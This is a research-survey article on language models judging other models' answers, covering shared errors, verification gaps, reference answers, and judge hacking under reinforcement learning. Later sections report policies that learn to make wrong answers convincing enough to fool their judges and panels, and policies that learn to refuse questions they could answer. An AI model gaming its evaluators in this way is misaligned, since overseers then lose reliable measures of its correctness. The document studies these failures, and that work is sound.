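Two models can share factual errors as well as tastes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), Qwen 2.5 72B judged answers to hard questions without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

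The team measured similarity by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues applied the same principle to the models' full probabilities instead of only their top answers.

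All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was usually weaker for larger judges. It fell from 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.42 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the small and large Llama 3.1 judges, but was 0.65 for both Gemma 2 judges. These are correlations, and the study doesn't show that making a judge less similar to the models it scores would make it fairer.

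Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts the policy's answer if the two match. Its false-positive rate is then

$$P(\text{judge wrong}\,|\,\text{policy wrong})\times P(\text{same answer}\,|\,\text{both wrong})$$

In a made-up example, a self-judge misses 90% of the questions the policy misses and repeats the policy's wrong answer on 90% of those, so it accepts 81% of the wrong answers. A larger judge from the same family misses 50% and repeats the wrong answer on 70% of those, so it accepts 35%. A judge from another family that also misses 50%, but repeats the wrong answer on only 60% of those, accepts 30%. A weaker judge from another family, with the same 60% repeat rate but a 70% miss rate, accepts 42%. In this example, greater ability helps far more than a change of family.

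Even unrelated models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. In a second dataset of 349 open models, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8.

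More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Judges improve with ability, but it may also become harder to find ones that make different errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by using each company's best model as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for those from the same company as the judge.

### What another family brings

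Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel from seven families provides. The nine judges classified how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation $\rho$, the number of effectively independent votes is

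$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8(0.391)} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On some of the shared errors, the models may interpret a sentence differently from most people. Either way, a developer can't expect one outside judge to catch everything that a judge from the same family misses.

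*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar overlap between language models and a specialised grading model from another company. Hou and colleagues also found that judges from different model families favoured answers with more varied citations. The preference ranged from 5.2 to 7.5 points across all four of their judges, compared with 1.8 points for people.

When model families differ in their preferences, a judge from another family doesn't necessarily have better ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about love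 and friendship higher.

The difference remained when the team trained reward models on identical preference data. It was already present in the pretrained models, and the contrast between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size. On this question, a larger model from the same family would show the family's preference more strongly. A developer who moves from a Gemma judge to a Llama judge would replace one family's values with another's. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and such differences might matter less when a judge compares full replies.

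Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, compared a second judge from the same model family as the first with second judges from other families. One model answered a question with a misleading hint, such as a claim that experts favour one option, and another model reviewed its reasoning. With false expert claims, Qwen 2.5 72B reviewing Qwen 2.5 7B reached 74.0% accuracy, while GPT-4o reviewing Qwen 2.5 72B reached 82.8%. GPT-4o reviewed a stronger model's reasoning, so the gap overstates the benefit of changing families.

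The choice of outside judge mattered at least as much. When the hint was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o's review left accuracy at 64.0%, slightly below the 65.5% Qwen 2.5 72B scored alone, while review by Zhipu's GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resisted most of the hints very well when it answered alone, but when the hint was a false claim about what the majority believed, accuracy after it reviewed Qwen's reasoning was only 40.0%. A developer should therefore test a judge from the policy's own family and several from other families on mistakes the policy makes, because neither a judge's family nor its score alone predicts which mistakes it will catch.

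## Can a judge grade answers it could not have written?

One intuition is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Filling in a sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking at each row, column and box. If most tasks are like this, a self-judge can tell right answers from wrong ones even on problems the policy usually fails, so its labels can help train the policy. The opposite intuition is that a judge that can't solve a problem can only rate how convincing an answer looks. A self-judge would then fail where the policy most needs correcting, and a larger judge would fail on any problem it can't solve.

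### The gap between generating and verifying

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a set of answers improves when a judge filters it. One model writes many answers to a question, a judge marks each one, and the researchers keep only the answers it accepts. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of the full set.

In one example, the question is how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three of five answers give the correct $10, so accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two of those three, along with a wrong answer that adds an imaginary $2 bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 points.

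More generally, suppose the writer is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The gap is then

$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}-a=\frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at+(1-a)f}$$

The example has $a=0.6$, $t=2/3$ and $f=1/2$. The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so even a fairly poor judge can help. The gap shrinks towards zero as $a$ approaches 1, because few errors are left to remove. A policy that imitated the kept answers perfectly would improve by exactly the size of the gap.

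### Model size and type of task

Song and colleagues tested every combination of four Qwen 2 base models, which had not been trained as assistants, as writer and judge. The models answered and judged school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the gap in percentage points when the judge reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10.

| Writer | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
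|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

When each model judged its own answers, the ones it kept were slightly better than the full set, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and a larger judge always produced a bigger gain. For a given judge, the gain generally shrinks as the writer gets larger, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. When the smallest model judged the largest model's answers, the ones it kept were worse than the full set.

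The gap also depends on the task. The same four models answered between 7% and 41% of trivia questions correctly, but none raised its accuracy by even 1 point by checking its answers. Checking adds so little because recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it.

On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, Qwen 2 72B raised its own accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by judging its own answers, but the three smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku should be ideal for a self-judge because a grid is simple to check in principle, but the judge still has to apply the rules without error. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of maths checking and very little sudoku checking.

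Self-judging also stops helping quickly. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen 1.5 models on their own maths answers, keeping only those the models had accepted, and the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size.

### Newer models and stronger writers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same measure with 37 models on nine tasks. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers by models in the same family, and most from judging answers by models in other families. Maths and logic problems gave larger gains than questions about specialist knowledge, in line with the earlier trivia result.

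Song and colleagues found that self-judging helps more as models get stronger, when the gain is measured relative to the room for improvement. But Lu and colleagues found almost no gain for the strongest families they tested, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen 3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A second check by the same model would then find little that the first one missed. This explanation seems plausible, but the families differ in many other ways.

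Some of the advantage of judging other families may come from differences in ability. Lu and colleagues averaged each judge's gain over all the writers outside its family, and for a strong judge those writers are mostly weaker models that make more obvious mistakes. Across families, gains fell as the judge's and writer's solutions became more alike, but models that write similar solutions are probably also closer in ability.

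*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well a judge catches wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen 3 32B on the same set of problems. Wrong answers from weak models tend to contain contradictions or visible slips. A strong model that misses a case early on usually reasons consistently from there, so its wrong answer looks like a good solution. The pattern held for nearly all 15 judges, so a bias of Qwen judges towards Qwen answers does not fully explain it.

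As a policy improves, a frozen judge will probably miss a larger share of the policy's remaining mistakes, even if training never exploits the judge's weaknesses.

A larger judge doesn't always solve this. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often the 15 models solved them. On medium problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%. When the writer was strong, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen 2.5 7B, and neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

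### Questions the judge gets wrong

Judges that solve more problems also judge better on average. For the 11 judges that Chen and colleagues tested, the correlation between solving and judging accuracy was 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code. Those figures probably overstate the link, because every pair included the judge's own answer, so a judge that always voted for itself would score higher the more problems it solved. Zhou and colleagues still found a strong correlation when judges graded answers from all 15 models, so voting for their own answers does not fully explain the link.

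How well a model can judge its own answers depends on the task. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B both to answer reasoning questions and to choose between its answers. Without a special prompt, the model solved 43% of problems about identifying geometric shapes and 50% of problems about tracking seven objects as people swap them. When two of its answers differed, it usually picked the right one on the tracking task but did barely better than chance on the shapes task. A misplaced swap may be easier for the model to detect than a misread shape. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead greatly improved the choices on the shapes task.

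*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared questions a judge could answer with questions it couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and people marked each answer as right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

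The table reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human markers and 1 for perfect agreement. A reference is an answer to the question, given to the judge along with the pair.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
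| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered wrongly. Those questions are probably also harder to grade, which would explain part of the drop. But giving the judge an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that lacking a correct answer was the main problem. Even without one, most of the judges did better than chance on questions they had failed, so checking was slightly easier than answering.

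### What a reference answer adds

A small judge with reference answers beat a larger judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references scored 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.63 on the rest, while GPT-4o without references scored 0.78 and 0.30. Weighting these scores by how many questions each model answered correctly gives roughly 0.71 for Qwen and 0.63 for GPT-4o. Qwen was also ahead when the judges graded one answer at a time, with 0.54 and 0.56 against 0.46 and 0.16. GPT-4o with references did better than either, so size still matters when judges have references.

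The reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well the five judges agreed with people when grading single answers to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average agreement was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that an editor had altered to contain a mistake. Such mistakes also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote 40 reference answers for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of them had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

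A self-judge therefore can't fix the problem by writing its own reference. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference cut agreement from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it then graded answers against its own mistake.

Expert references are slow to produce. Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and verify, so a team of five would need about a year to cover 10,000 prompts at that rate. A developer can save effort by having experts check a model's answers instead of writing new ones. Verified answers from GPT-4o raised agreement to 0.61, most of the way to the experts' 0.69. This only works on questions that some available model can answer.

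Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that contradicted what judges had learned in training, and found that the judges often graded by their own knowledge instead. This helps when the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges correctly overrule a few wrong references. But a weak judge with a false belief could also overrule a correct reference, although the table suggests that judges mostly defer.

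### Making the judge answer first

A judge can also solve the problem itself and then compare answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that the order matters and derives a limit on how many wrong answers such a judge can accept.

As with the shared mistakes discussed earlier, a judge that accepts only matches passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, $c$ the policy's answer and $s$ the answer the judge commits to, then

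$$P(s=c\,|\,c\neq y^*)\;\leq\;P(s\neq y^*\,|\,c\neq y^*)$$

The left side is the false-positive rate, and the right side is the judge's error rate on problems the policy got wrong. If the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's, a developer can measure that error rate by having the judge solve the problems alone.

In the experiment, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 93% of GSM8K problems. If it judged answers by solving each problem independently and accepting only matches, it would therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It then judged answers from a policy that had already been trained to win its approval. When its prompt showed the policy's answer and told it to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That is about ten times the ceiling, so it can't have been judging independently, and seeing the policy's answer must have swayed it.

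When the judge had to write its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in the prompt, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 0.012. That is about one acceptance, since the sample contained only about 90 wrong answers. On the full test of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted almost the same share of wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

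Before any training, the policy was right 21% of the time. When the judge simply scored its answers, it accepted 96% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. By the formula for the gap, about 28% of the accepted answers were right, compared with about 96% with blind solving.

The 0.07 ceiling is based on the judge's accuracy across all problems, but the relevant figure is its accuracy on the problems the policy fails. Suppose a policy solves 80% of problems and the judge solves 93%. If the policy also fails every problem the judge gets wrong, the judge is wrong on 7 of every 20 problems the policy fails, and the ceiling is 0.35. In the experiment the policy failed most problems, so the judge's accuracy on those failures can't have differed much from its overall accuracy.

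The policy failed so often because it had to answer in a short format without reasoning. The judge had the same weights but could solve nearly all the problems, which made it more like a stronger judge than a true self-judge. If both had the same chance to reason, they would often make the same mistakes. If the judge always reached the policy's answer, it would accept everything. The bound allows this, since the judge's accuracy on the policy's failures would be zero and the ceiling would be 1.

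In a test of how a weaker judge performs on programming problems, Qwen 3 1.7B wrote 16 programs per problem, and a judge picked the ones it approved of. The table shows how far the judge's approval of its picks exceeded the share of them that passed hidden tests.

| Judge | Scores the program directly | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B (self-judge) | 0.588 | 0.637 |
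| Qwen 3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Committing to its own solution first made the self-judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing first helped the 8B judge, and a 14B judge that also committed first did about as well, at 0.225. Correct programs can differ in their text, so the judges couldn't rely on an exact match, and the bound doesn't strictly apply.

The method also makes the judge reject every right answer it failed to find, since it accepts only its own. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this in ordinary judging, where models often work out a solution for comparison. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. A judge that commits to an answer first loses any advantage that checking has over producing. It can help a policy catch up with the judge, but it can't reward the policy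 for solving a problem the judge can't solve. This is a serious limit for a self-judge, but matters less when the judge is well ahead of the policy.

### Tasks with no single answer

None of this carries over directly to essays, advice or most conversation. Two good essays on the same question will never match, so a judge that accepts only essays matching its own would reject both. If the judge instead accepts essays that seem close enough to its own, it is again giving an opinion, and the bound no longer holds.

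References are less reliable when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that where only one answer was acceptable, a reference raised the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain comes from the judge being able to match a right answer to the reference. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

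Even experts may disagree about what a good answer must contain. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 considered one missing legal provision decisive. Three language models scored it between 5.5 and 6, but their close agreement does not show which examiner was right.

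A judge could commit to something other than an answer, such as a list of requirements it writes before reading the essay. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* leaves this to future work. The list would stop the essay from influencing the standard, but the standard could still be wrong.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges a reference solution as guidance but doesn't require answers to match it. It also has them grade three control answers for each case: the reference itself, the reference for a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A developer could run the same controls on a self-judge and a larger judge before training, and drop any judge that gives high marks to the last two.

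## How does each judge hold up as the model trains against it?

A judge that grades the policy's answers well before training can still fail during training, because training changes the answers it has to grade. Judge hacking occurs when training raises the judge's approval without raising true quality. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because if the policy occasionally writes a wrong answer that the judge accepts, training makes similar answers more common.

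Many of the experiments on judge hacking use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight. GRPO then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

### Why accuracy before training can mislead

A judge's accuracy is an average over the answers the policy writes now. Training depends more on the judge's worst mistakes, provided the policy can find them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which mistakes a policy finds first. Their judges compared each maths answer with a reference, but sometimes accepted answers with no real mathematics in them. The team sorted these empty answers into 14 kinds and calculated each kind's exposure before training:

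$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers of this kind, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.2% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about once every two steps. The policy will probably exploit the first flaw sooner, although the judge is worse at catching the second.

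In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a fine-tuned judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. It exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

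Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty answers to the policy's starting data, because the original policy wrote only 19 of them in about 175,000 attempts. Ordinary wrong answers don't have to be added. When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge of the same size, about half of the policy's first sampled answers were wrong, and the judge accepted 56% of those, which is more than a quarter of all the first answers.

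Exploitation in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues occurred only on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain why. The algorithm divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of the group's scores. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets a training weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if it accepts six. On a hard problem, the only answer the judge accepts may be a flawed one, which training then reinforces strongly. A judge's mistakes therefore do the most damage on problems that the policy usually fails, which may also be the problems a developer has most to gain from.

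### Judges of different sizes on school maths

Wang ran the closest direct test of how a judge's size affects judge hacking. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen 2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems against frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Wang gave the judges each problem and solution but no reference answer, set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, and then kept it fixed.

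In the table, discrimination is how often the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training. Random guessing would give 0.50. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started with an accuracy of 0.61 on held-out problems, and the 0.5-billion-parameter policy started at 0.33.

| Policy | Judge | Discrimination | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
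|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
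| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The Qwen 2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters is close to a self-judge for the larger policy, since it is the same size and from the same family but was fine-tuned differently. When the policy trained against this judge, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43, while the judge came to accept nearly everything. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy was still 0.61 at the end, so the larger judge prevented the damage but didn't measurably improve the policy. No combination raised accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, which is about the size of the sampling error.

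Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 0.22 to 0.54, which is 0.41 of the distance from 0.22 to 1. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's starting discrimination (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool the better judges less deeply. The interval should probably be wider, because it treats the combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

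In all three families that Wang tested at more than one size, the larger judge held up better, but size was a poor guide across families. The smaller policy fooled the 7-billion Qwen judge to a depth of 0.37, the 8-billion Llama judge to 0.67 and the 7-billion OLMo judge to 0.85. Starting discrimination doesn't fully explain the spread. The 8-billion Llama judge and the 3-billion Qwen judge both started at 0.84, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more deeply (0.82). Starting discrimination may also fail to predict how well specialised judges hold up. Wang's judges were general models working from a prompt, and in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the accurate judge that had extra training for its job proved easy to exploit.

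The 5-point gain from rewarding true correctness, mentioned earlier, was for the larger policy. The smaller policy gained only about 2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress against the 7-billion-parameter judge is weak evidence about that judge. Its collapses are stronger evidence about the two weakest judges, because it ended at 0.09 and 0.02 with them but at 0.32 with the true reward. Wang ran the true-reward control only twice per policy.

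A developer watching the training run could easily have missed the problem, because in 11 of the 12 combinations the answers that the policy sampled during training became more accurate for a while. With the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Wang checked four combinations and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. It gave its most likely answer more often, but that answer was no more likely to be right than before.

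The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic error and 28 misread the problem. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in nearly every combination, so a limit on length would not have removed them.

### Training on the model's own approval

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests a true self-judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote four answers to each training question and judged its own answers. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 held-out GSM8K problems, the judge's approval rose from 0.716 to 0.938 on average over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

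When the original model served as a frozen judge on a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% before training to 89% after. A more lenient judge can't explain that rise, because the judge was fixed; the answers had become more convincing. The share also rose when larger models judged themselves, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In a control run that replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval did not inflate.

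Other judges, not used in training, then rated the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The panel accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. The figures are for the run in which the panel did best.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B (self) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
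| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge is 3.5 times the policy's size, but it accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejected a third of the right ones, up from a quarter before training. It was therefore hardly better than the self-judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

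Training against an unrelated judge helped, but that judge still overstated the policy's accuracy. After training, the Llama judge's approval exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the self-judge on the same sample of problems.

These large gaps depend on the short-answer format, which ruled out reasoning and kept the policy's accuracy near 0.20. If accuracy is $a$, a judge that approves every answer overstates it by $1-a$, the maximum possible. That maximum was 0.79 at the start of this experiment, close to the observed gap of 0.735. When the models could reason before answering, their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 and the gaps were 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct.

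Those gaps were smaller because there were fewer wrong answers to accept, not because the judge had become better at catching them. In one of the high-accuracy runs, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. A frozen self-judge may therefore do little harm on tasks the policy has nearly mastered, but it can't improve the policy much there either.

Self-judgement can also hold up when it supplies only a small part of the reward. *StraTA* (2026) rewarded an agent mainly for completing tasks and added a small reward based on the agent's own judgement of which steps had gone wrong. Measured against GPT-5.5's judgements, the agent's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. The agent could gain little by judging its own steps too favourably, because most of its reward came from completing tasks.

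### Panels under training pressure

A panel should be harder to fool if its members make different mistakes. After training, the panel in the table accepted 55% of the wrong answers (the average over three runs was 65%). That was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone, which accepted 57%. If the panel's three judges had made independent errors at their individual rates, it would have accepted 47%.

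Training makes this overlap worse when all the judges respond to how convincing an answer looks. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with convincingness $s$. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, then

$$E\left[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\right] \;\geq\; E[q_1(s)]\;E[q_2(s)]\;E[q_3(s)]$$

Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those but only 30% of the others. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 22% of the time. Because the same answers tend to fool all three, they do so 38% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 73%.

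*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also reports that training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. The policy's answers had become convincing to language models more generally, rather than relying on separate tricks for each judge.

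Averaging several judges' scores doesn't prevent over-optimization either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen 3 policy on the average of its own verdict and those of three frozen judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising.

Judges can also wrongly reject the same correct answers, and training amplifies those errors too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. One judge of similar size accepted so many wrong answers at its normal setting that the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

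At the strictest setting, the judges doubted many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy knew 187 of these capitals before training. Afterward, it refused to answer 89% to 98% of them, depending on the judge. None of those questions had appeared in training, and the policy learned to refuse them from only 12 of its 750 training questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital about 95% of the time. With a majority vote of five judges, the two policies refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, because the judges doubted the same answers. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, the policies refused none.

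Yue and Vance also tried a frozen signal from the policy itself. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. They then rewarded the policy for giving the most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. This gave an average score of 69.9 across both policies and three question sets, on a scale where always saying "I don't know" scores 50. Training with the answer key gave 70.1, and training with Sonnet as the judge gave 71.9. A separate Qwen judge of about the policies' size gave 68.3 at the best of its three strictness settings. Sonnet also helped grade the final answers, which may explain part of its lead.

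This use of a self-judge resists hacking because the target is fixed before training begins. The policy can't raise its reward by explaining a wrong answer more persuasively, much as it can't sway a judge that commits to an answer first. But the vote will reward any mistake the untrained model makes consistently. The method also needs short answers that a program can match, so it wouldn't work for essays or advice.

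### Writing, advice and other open-ended tasks

Without an answer key, researchers usually measure judge hacking with a stronger judge that the policy never trained against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen 3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which had learned from Reddit votes on stories. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then wrote pairs of stories throughout their training, and a frozen judge picked the better story in each pair.

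Larger judges produced better policies, and for judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, the gains continued well beyond the policy's own size of 4 billion parameters. Accuracy before training was again misleading, because judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference more often at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the direct judge's policy peaked at 961 and the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training.

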